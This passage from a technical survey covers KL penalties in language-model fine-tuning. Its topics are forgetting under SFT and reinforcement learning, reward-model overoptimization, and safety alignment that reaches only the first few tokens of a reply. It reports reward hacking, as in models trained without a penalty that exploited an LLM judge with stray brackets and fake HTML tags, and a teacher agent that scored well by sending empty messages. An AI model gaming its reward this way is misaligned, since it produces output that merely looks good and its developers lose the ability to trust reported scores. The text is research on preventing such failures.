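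*Retaining by Doing* reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number built from given numbers. SFT on a larger model's answers raised its Countdown score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points without lowering that average. Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed this trade-off little, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. The penalty therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning forgets less in these experiments.

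Sampling takes a lot of compute, so it matters in practice how fresh the samples must be. *Retaining by Doing* also ran SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written before training. The models forgot heavily, even though this data resembles the closest-solution data that worked so well in the toy task. One likely reason is that each prompt came with at most five saved answers and the models went over them twice, so they could drift toward those particular answers instead of the full distribution behind them. The measured KL fits this explanation, at 52 nats with the saved answers and 2.6 with GRPO for Llama-3.2-1B trained on instruction following. Generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data removed most of the forgetting.

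The paper's correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting (an $R^2$ of 0.27) is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it looks, because it pools three tasks on which the KL has very different scales. GRPO moved Llama-3.2-1B by 71 nats on Countdown without any forgetting, while SFT on saved answers moved Qwen2.5-1.5B by 3 nats on general knowledge questions and lowered its scores elsewhere by 14 points. Within each task, the paper's figures give correlations of 0.90 for Countdown, 0.90 for general knowledge and 0.75 for instruction following. Much of that correlation comes from the difference between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. Between the two kinds of SFT, a larger KL often went with less forgetting. New-task KL therefore seems useful for comparing quite different runs on one task, but no fixed number of nats is safe for every task.

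*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that both safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuning increased the KL per token. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found the usual advantage for reinforcement learning on science questions, but also slower learning. It concluded that output KL did not fully predict what the model forgot.

### What the theory assumes about old behaviour

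Reinforcement learning preserves more than SFT. This may seem odd, because SFT minimises a forward KL from the training data to the model, which has a reputation for covering every mode, while RL minimises a reverse KL, which is supposed to abandon modes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) explains the result using a model with two modes, one for old behaviour and one for new.

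Let $b$ be the probability that the model gives to old behaviour, and suppose the two modes don't overlap. When SFT uses only new data, its loss contains the term

$$\ln \frac{1}{1-b},$$

which is 1.39 at $b = 0.75$, 0.69 at $b = 0.5$ and zero at $b = 0$. Every bit of probability left on old behaviour raises the loss, so the best solution abandons it completely, even if the model represents the old behaviour perfectly. A reverse KL toward a target that gives old behaviour a share $a$ contains a different term:

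$$b \ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

This is smallest at $b = a$, so the old behaviour survives.

The comparison is uneven because the target for the reverse KL includes the old behaviour and the target for SFT does not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a quarter of the SFT data is old, the best solution keeps a quarter of the probability on old behaviour. InstructGPT also mixed pretraining data into its training to limit forgetting. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty puts old behaviour into the target, so the theory doesn't explain why GRPO forgot so little without one.

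A simulation in *Retaining by Doing* suggests a limit to this protection. The reverse KL preserved the old mode when the model already had a second mode near the new task, but as the distance to the new task grew, it caused forgetting too. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that forgetting stayed low only when on-policy reinforcement learning was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA. Removing any one of the three brought forgetting back.

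### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many datasets contain only good examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples for on-policy training by having one model act as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the question and an expert's answer, while the student is given only the question. The student writes a reply, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in that reply, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

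Self-distillation depends on the teacher being both good and close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them when shown an example answer. The model shown the example, which serves as the teacher, was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT. A model trained on three skills in a row kept the earlier ones with self-distillation, but with SFT it lost each skill as training moved on to the next.

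The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. On chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, which learned too little from the examples, but beat SFT by four points with 7 billion weights and seven points with 14 billion. The method stays close to existing behaviour and had trouble making large changes to it, such as turning a model that answered directly into one that reasons step by step.

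In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from SDPO, a related method whose teacher sees solutions or feedback. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. In its most stable form, SDPO first raised the mathematics score from 33% to 56%, compared with 45% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, mathematics had fallen back to 34%, and tool use had dropped from its original 49% to 10%. In a version whose teacher followed the student more quickly, scores collapsed to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

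Wang and colleagues explain that the teacher determines which policy the model is trained toward, even when on-policy sampling determines the replies it trains on. In the example with replies A, B and C, a teacher that has seen C in the answer key may always choose C. That policy is 0.92 nats farther from the starting model than the closest successful policy, but succeeds no more often. They prove that this extra distance equals the KL from the teacher's policy to the closest policy with the same success rate.

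The two sets of results probably differ because the teachers and tasks differed. Wang and colleagues found that learning from the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers helped on tool use, where the reasoning was short, but hurt on mathematics and science, where it was long and contained many patterns unrelated to correctness. The harm was greater when the teacher changed quickly. Self-distillation seems sensible for short, well-defined skills, but the evidence doesn't support using it by default for a long series of different tasks.

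### Losses outside the training task

Several 2026 papers dispute the idea that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier studies used tasks that were probably in the models' pretraining data. They trained vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on five recently released tasks in sequence, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting of earlier tasks. Adding GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning and did not prevent the forgetting.

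They trace the failure to the prompts on which GRPO measures the KL. The penalty covers the task being learned, while forgetting happens on tasks learned before. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\, D},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum reply length in tokens, and $D$ is the average forward KL per token on the old task. With replies of up to 200 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, a $D$ of 0.0001 nats guarantees a loss of no more than 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats the guarantee is already empty, since it allows a loss of 100 points. The bound identifies the right prompts on which to measure change, but it is too loose to set a practical limit.

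Averages can hide this kind of damage. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights on one visual task at a time. Scores on a test of counting objects in images fell by up to 67%, but science and reasoning scores rose, so the average barely moved. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst results separately. The problem may be largely confined to models that handle images, since the four text-only models they trained forgot little to begin with.

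Where we measure change also matters in text models. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and tested them on seven unrelated benchmarks. They used SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a separate teacher model assigns probabilities to the tokens of the student's own replies. They measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that never exceeds 0.69 nats. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracy changes in percentage points and divergences in hundredths of a nat.

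| Training | Accuracy, maths | Accuracy, other tasks | Divergence, maths | Divergence, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.8 | −4.5 | 7.70 | 2.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | +6.5 | +0.2 | 4.06 | 0.34 |
| Distillation from its own SFT version | +2.2 | −2.7 | 7.08 | 1.94 |
| Distillation from its own reinforcement-learning version | +6.2 | −0.2 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B base | −1.9 | −2.7 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
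| Self-distillation with the solution shown | −0.6 | −0.5 | 2.31 | 0.19 |

Distillation from Qwen3-8B shows that change on the new task is not a general measure of forgetting. It changed the model's predictions on mathematics far less than reinforcement learning did, yet the model lost 2.7 points on other tasks. Qwen3-8B differs from the student on every subject, and distillation transferred some of those general differences even through mathematics problems. Change on the other tasks tracks the losses much better, and Xu and colleagues found that it was more consistently linked to forgetting across methods.

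The student distilled from an SFT-trained teacher lost capabilities even though it trained only on its own replies. On-policy data makes a small change more likely but can't guarantee one if the training signal pushes the model far from where it started.

### Training with and without the penalty

The KL penalty has mixed results. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, used GRPO to train the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on visual reasoning and compared runs with and without the penalty.

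| | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| With the KL penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| Without the KL penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |

The penalty more than halved the gain on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and removed over a third of the gain on MathVerse. But the run without a penalty was less stable, and its reasoning score began to decline later in training. The run with a penalty stayed ahead on general benchmarks, though Hong and colleagues show this only in a chart.

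They then relaxed the penalty where it seemed to do the most harm, on correct replies to hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, the penalty on the successful reply drops to about 29% of its usual strength. This raised the MathVista score to 66.1, higher than in the run with no penalty. Combined with a measure against long wrong answers, the method also outperformed the original model on both general benchmarks. A uniform penalty therefore seems too strong for rare successes, which need the largest rise in probability.

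These results seem to conflict with those of Luo and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues, who found that GRPO's penalty failed to prevent forgetting. The results probably differ because Hong and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of charts, science questions and geometry, which resembles the general benchmarks they wanted to protect. According to Luo and colleagues' analysis, a penalty on the current task should help when old and new tasks are similar. However, Hong and colleagues' comparison is only modest evidence that the penalty protects old abilities, because they tested one small model and reported no figures for the general benchmarks.

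### Which kind of small change matters

If protection depends on the inputs where a penalty applies, the natural remedy is to apply it to many kinds of input. That normally requires a large collection of text and images covering everything worth keeping. Kumar and colleagues do without such a collection by using content-free anchoring, which feeds the model fixed sequences of random tokens and penalises it when its next-token predictions differ from those of a frozen copy. With few sequences, carefully chosen real examples worked better, but with a moderate number, random sequences did at least as well.

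Across nine combinations of task and model size, the method's worst loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. Every alternative lost at least 36% on some benchmark. The alternatives included GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task, elastic weight consolidation, and Luo and colleagues' method, which restricts movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. The developers tested their own method, so the margin may be smaller in independent tests. Their theory also predicts that random sequences will not protect abilities closely related to the new task.

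Weight distance is still somewhat useful for comparing smaller and larger versions of the same change. When Wang and colleagues moved a self-distilled model halfway back to its original weights, it regained some of the logic and science performance it had lost, but lost part of its gain in mathematics. Xu and colleagues found that the direction of the change matters too. Extending the weight change from reinforcement learning beyond its original length caused little loss on other tasks, whereas extending the change from SFT increased forgetting much faster. LoRA's results on forgetting are also mixed, so there is little reason to rely on low rank to preserve capabilities.

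The evidence therefore favours small changes in outputs over small changes in weights, provided that developers measure the outputs on the abilities they want to keep. KL on the new task is a useful warning sign when there are too many abilities to test, but a model can have a low KL and still lose something important. *RL's Razor*, *Retaining by Doing* and *OPDArena* trained language models with at most 14 billion weights, so they don't show how well the link between KL and forgetting holds in the largest models.

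## Whether staying close protects against a flawed reward

Developers also use a KL penalty because rewards contain errors. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons of replies from the reference model or something close to it, so they score similar replies fairly reliably. Nobody has checked their scores for very different replies, and training favours the highest-scoring replies, including overrated ones. Keeping the policy near the reference model should limit the damage from these errors, because its replies stay similar to those the reward model scores accurately.

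This argument assumes that a small KL divergence keeps overrated replies rare, and that rare errors are too small to matter. It also assumes that the reference model is safe to stay close to.

A limit on KL divergence only loosely restricts how often a policy gives replies that are rare under the reference model. If the reference model gives a certain kind of bad reply once in a million tries, a policy only 0.1 nats away can give it 1.2% of the time, and a policy 1 nat away can give it 9.5% of the time. How much this matters depends on how wrong the reward is about those replies.

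### An experiment with a known true reward

Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of each reply, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

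Some runs used reinforcement learning. Others used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone. It draws $n$ replies from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $u$ is the share of the starting model's replies that score lower than a given reply, best-of-n makes that reply $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

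which is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL reaches 4 times its value at the peak on the best-of-n curve, or 7.4 times on the reinforcement-learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL of 10 nats. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO.

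Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL distance as that of the smaller policy. But reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did to reach the same point, so no single distance is safe for every method.

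Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various strengths, the gold score at any given KL stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, which they compare to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They tested it with only one policy size and one proxy size, and PPO's clipping slowed the policy's drift even in runs without a penalty.

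Early stopping still helps, since a run that stops near the peak avoids the decline. But choosing where to stop requires some measure of true quality, which developers lack when they rely on a proxy.

Another option is to collect new comparisons as the policy moves and retrain the reward model on them, so that its accurate region moves too. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and distances add up across rounds, dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the final gold score. At the distance where the score originally peaked, four rounds would make it 2.4 times as high. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds, so this is a rough guide at best.

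### When errors have heavy tails

Random error alone doesn't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, each normally distributed with variance 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the KL penalty is 4 nats from the reference model. Its average proxy score has risen by 4 points, and its average true quality by 2. A weaker penalty would raise both figures further, so true quality never declines, even though the proxy overstates the improvement.

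Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this also holds for distributions other than the normal if the errors are independent of true quality, both are light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small KL. In the proof, the policy does this by moving a little probability onto replies with enormous errors. Suppose the reference model gives a reply with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so errors above $t$ average $1.5t$. Each policy in the table gives replies with errors above $t$ more often and otherwise copies the reference model.

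| Error threshold $t$ | Share of replies above $t$, reference | Share above $t$, policy | KL (nats) | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1% | 0.22 | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | 1,500 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 0.0045 | 15,000 |

The score rises while the KL shrinks. The last policy behaves like the reference model 99.99% of the time, so its true quality has hardly changed. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, since even at $\beta = 1{,}000$ the penalty takes only 4.5 points off this policy's score. If the errors were light-tailed instead, with a chance $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, raising the average score by 150 points would require a KL of at least 145 nats.

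This theorem describes what the objective permits. A reply that appears once in 10²⁴ samples would never be sampled in a real training run, so a policy could reach it only through a series of less extreme replies. Kwa and colleagues also think reward and KL are more likely to grow together in practice.

When errors are independent of true quality, the KL penalty does little to protect the policy. If the errors have light tails, the policy improves even as the penalty weakens, and if they have heavy tails, no penalty is strong enough. A penalty is most useful when errors are moderate but depend on the quality of the reply. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is exact for very good and very bad replies, but has noise with variance 4 for replies within one point of average. Keeping only replies that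 score above 1 moves the policy 1.0 nats and raises average quality to 0.74. Keeping only those above 3 moves it 3.0 nats, but average quality is 0.34, because most of the remaining replies are mediocre ones whose scores were raised by noise.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because the two real reward models Kwa and colleagues examined seemed light-tailed. These were Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-weight model based on Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

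They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama 7B-chat, but its average reward would be only about 0.026 higher. This is reassuring, but they tested two fairly small reward models and could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

Capping the reward removes this particular danger, because a reward with an upper limit can't be heavy-tailed, but the cap can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

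### When the reference model is only an imitation

A policy can also go wrong because the reference model is a poor guide to acceptable behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers reference models that imitate people, as pretrained language models do. Even if those people are trustworthy, the penalty measures the policy's distance from the model's imitation of them.

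Suppose a person never takes a certain action and an imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator does very well on the measure that pretraining minimises. Yet a policy identical to the imitator has an infinite KL from the person, even though its KL from the imitator is zero.

A careful imitator of a person has seen only a limited record of their behaviour, so it has to assign some probability to things they would never do. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-maximising actions. Data from before the event fits both equally well.

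If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator assigns about a millionth of its probability to the switching hypotheses. After the event, a policy that behaves as those hypotheses predict is at most 13.9 nats from the imitator, however long it continues. Nearly all of that distance accumulates at the start, because once the switch has happened, the imitator also predicts that the new behaviour will continue.

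More training data helps very little. Simple events that have never happened before become harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly. Their imitator can't be built, and real language models approximate it only loosely. Still, the argument explains why an optimiser might find bad behaviour that is simple to describe and therefore adds little KL divergence.

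Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference model. The agent's reward was how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. A fixed penalty for diverging from the reference model was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy that scored so well that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning. So they built into the policy a hard limit on divergence of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

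With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, and staying silent after that added very little KL. With a budget of 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

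Under the same total KL limit, the 20-nat agent sent a larger share of empty messages in longer conversations, even though its average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend watching the total KL of a conversation rather than the KL per token.

Seven runs with a crude reward are modest evidence, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of them because the agent had learned too little. They also did not directly measure how far the agent was from human behaviour. They infer that it was more than 10 nats away because it seems implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 would contain a teacher who keeps saying nothing. But the experiment does show that an agent can sustain strange behaviour while diverging little from the pretrained model.

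The proposed remedy is a pessimistic reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person assigns, rather than averaging over the hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses remain plausible and give three actions the probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The pessimistic reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0). These probabilities sum to 0.8, so the agent asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

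If one of the plausible hypotheses is correct, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the probability that the person would take it. Limiting the KL from this reference model therefore also limits the KL from the person, and rules out anything the person would never do. Requests for help become rarer over time. However, nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a large model, and an agent held this close to human behaviour may not get far beyond human ability.

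### Dropping the penalty in reasoning training

Much of the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models replaces the learned reward model with a check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution. A check has fewer errors to exploit, so there is less reason to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. A model learning to write long chains of reasoning may also need to move far from that point.

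Many developers have therefore dropped the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that trained without it. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements, so good results alone don't show whether it helps.

Direct comparisons are more informative. According to the survey, Open-Reasoner-Zero found that a KL penalty was unnecessary for large-scale training and held back growth in reply length. Skywork-OR1 added the penalty when training a 7-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The KL fell quickly toward zero and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving, so Skywork-OR1 dropped the penalty.

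Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. They kept a very small penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$) because it made training more stable and kept the replies varied. They argue that the case for dropping it applies mainly to base models, which have to change a great deal before they reason well. Skywork-OR1's result doesn't fit this explanation, since that project also started from a distilled model. The penalty more likely worked for Liu, Diao and colleagues because it was tiny and they kept moving the reference model.

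Large open models from 2025 also differ in whether their training used the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without it and Kimi K2 was trained with it. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.001.

Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends on the reward. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with either a rule that checked answers or another language model as the judge. The figures are percent accuracy on test problems.

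| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 1.5 billion weights, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 billion weights, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion weights, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

When a rule set the reward, the penalty made the smaller model worse and didn't improve the larger one, but when a judge set it, the penalty prevented a severe failure in the larger model. Models trained without a penalty learned to exploit the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had access to the correct answer. So although the penalty wasn't needed for checkable mathematics, dropping it could be a serious mistake when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge.

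### Resetting the reference model

A fixed reference model becomes more restrictive as the policy improves, because the policy has to move further from it to keep learning. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term can eventually dominate the loss. Its solution was to reset the reference model from time to time to a recent copy of the policy. In one case, continuing the first run led to a sharp drop in programming scores, and a reset restored progress. The resets also cleared the optimizer's running averages, and later runs sometimes changed the data or the reward, so the new reference model may not account for all of the improvement.

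At the optimum, resetting the reference model is the same as weakening the penalty. By the closed-form solution, the best policy in the first round is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If this policy becomes the next reference model, the second round multiplies by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ again. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a single round at $\beta/k$.

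The three-reply example from earlier shows how this can hide a large change. Four rounds at $\beta = 2$ end at the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$, which raises the probability of the best reply, C, from 5% to 52%. The policy moves at most 0.08 nats from its current reference model in each round, but it finishes 1.11 nats from the original. With enough rounds, it would give C almost every time. Anyone who relies on the penalty to limit the effect of a flawed reward therefore also has to keep measuring the KL from the original model.

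Real training doesn't reach the optimum in each round, and resets can work better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and compared the results with reference summaries, using a large reward model as the true judge. Pythia-1B won 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% with a carefully tuned fixed penalty. No fixed value of $\beta$ matched the resets. Resets also raised the win rates of two of the other three models, from 68.5% to 76.4% and from 54.1% to 70.2%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at about 82%.

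They attribute the improvement to the late part of each round. Once the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles into a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. They also found that the reward model was more accurate about the policy's replies at that stage. They reset after a fixed number of steps, usually well after the reward had stopped rising. Resetting as soon as progress stalls might lose some of this benefit.

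### Alternatives from 2026

This explanation led Ackermann and colleagues to replace the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared length of the gradient. They suspect that overrated replies often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a small change in the reply causes a large change in its score. The gradient tends to be large near such a peak, so the new penalty pushes training toward flatter regions instead of back toward the reference model.

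Calculating the new penalty exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates it by computing the gradient $g$, shifting the weights slightly along $g$, and computing the gradient again on the same replies. In the mathematics runs, this raised the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, an increase that hardly matters because generating the replies takes 7.4 seconds.

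The table shows how often, in percent, models trained on general instructions beat a set of reference replies. GPT-4.1 nano provided the training preferences and judged the results.

| Qwen2.5 size | SFT model | No penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
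| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Every run used early stopping, yet training with a KL penalty still beat training without one at all three sizes. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty does no more than early stopping, so the warning about training settings was justified. The training algorithms may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping restrained the policy in every run, whereas Ackermann and colleagues took only one step per batch, so clipping had no effect.

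Gradient regularization also did best on the school mathematics problems. With the language-model judge, it raised accuracy to 41.0% for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger one. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model in the study, resets did slightly better than gradient regularization.

The theory behind the method is less convincing than the results. It assumes that replies vary continuously and that the true reward changes smoothly between similar replies, but changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward could have broad, flat regions where it is wrong, and that their method might steer a policy into them. They didn't see this happen, but they tested models with at most 3 billion weights.

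*ARMOR* (2026) studies a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the model learns habits that work only on the training problems. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued training with the peak model as the reference. With $\beta$ at 0.1 or below, the penalty only delayed the score's decline. At $\beta = 1$, the score neither fell nor improved.

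They blame the reverse KL, which penalises lost variety only lightly. Their measurements partly support this, since stronger penalties reduced the reverse KL much more than the forward KL. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the optimum of the penalised objective keeps equally rewarded solutions in their original proportions. So the loss of variety may come from how training approaches the optimum and not from the objective.

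ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. For each problem, it adds one correct solution written by the reference model to the solutions that the policy has just sampled, so that training keeps reinforcing methods that already worked. It also applies PPO-style clipping to a mixture of the two models, $\alpha\pi + (1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\alpha$ is the policy's share. This lets the policy change more on tokens with high probability under the reference model. If a token has probability 0.01 under the current policy and 0.2 under the reference model, ordinary clipping with a 20% limit lets training raise the token's probability to 0.012 in one batch. Clipping the mixture with $\alpha = 0.9$ raises that maximum to 0.016.

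On AIME 2025, the best checkpoints from ordinary training scored 15.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 28.1% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Continuing training with ARMOR raised these scores to 18.1% and 34.5%. When Huang and colleagues removed the reference model's solutions, performance eventually collapsed. When they removed the mixture instead, training remained stable but performance peaked lower. Resetting the reference model every 80 to 160 steps also helped.

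However, ARMOR has not been tested with a flawed reward. It checks the reference model's solutions for correctness to choose which ones to reinforce, so with an unreliable judge it could reinforce overrated replies.

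## What small changes leave intact inside the model

Training that changes a model only slightly leaves most of it intact, possibly including the behaviour the training was meant to remove. Alignment is shallow when the trained behaviour depends on a small part of the output or the network, and the model can still produce the earlier behaviour.

Researchers call alignment "shallow" in three senses. It is shallow in the output if training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. It is shallow in the network if training made a small adjustment, perhaps in a few layers or directions, and left the existing mechanisms working as before. It is shallow in content if the model learned a style of answering but little new knowledge or skill. Alignment can be shallow in one sense but not another. For example, a change spread across every layer of a network may still affect little more than the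 opening words of a reply.

### The first few tokens

The best-known evidence for shallowness in the output comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). Aligned models usually begin their refusals with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and an aligned version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

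They then gave the base models such openings to continue. The figures are the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The aligned models gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time with no opening supplied, and supplying a five-word opening made the base models look about as safe. Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, and a base model has learned how they continue. Safety training could therefore make a model refuse reliably by changing only how its replies begin.

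To test whether real training does this, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 requests with harmful answers written by another model. They measured the KL divergence between the aligned model's next-token probabilities and the base model's at each token of these answers. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

On harmful answers, a low KL at late positions means that training did much less to make harmful text unlikely once an answer had begun. It would be harmless if the text were refusals, because base models already continue refusals well.

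Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example replies for SFT almost never start to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, the policy soon opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so the reward model rarely scores replies that open any other way.

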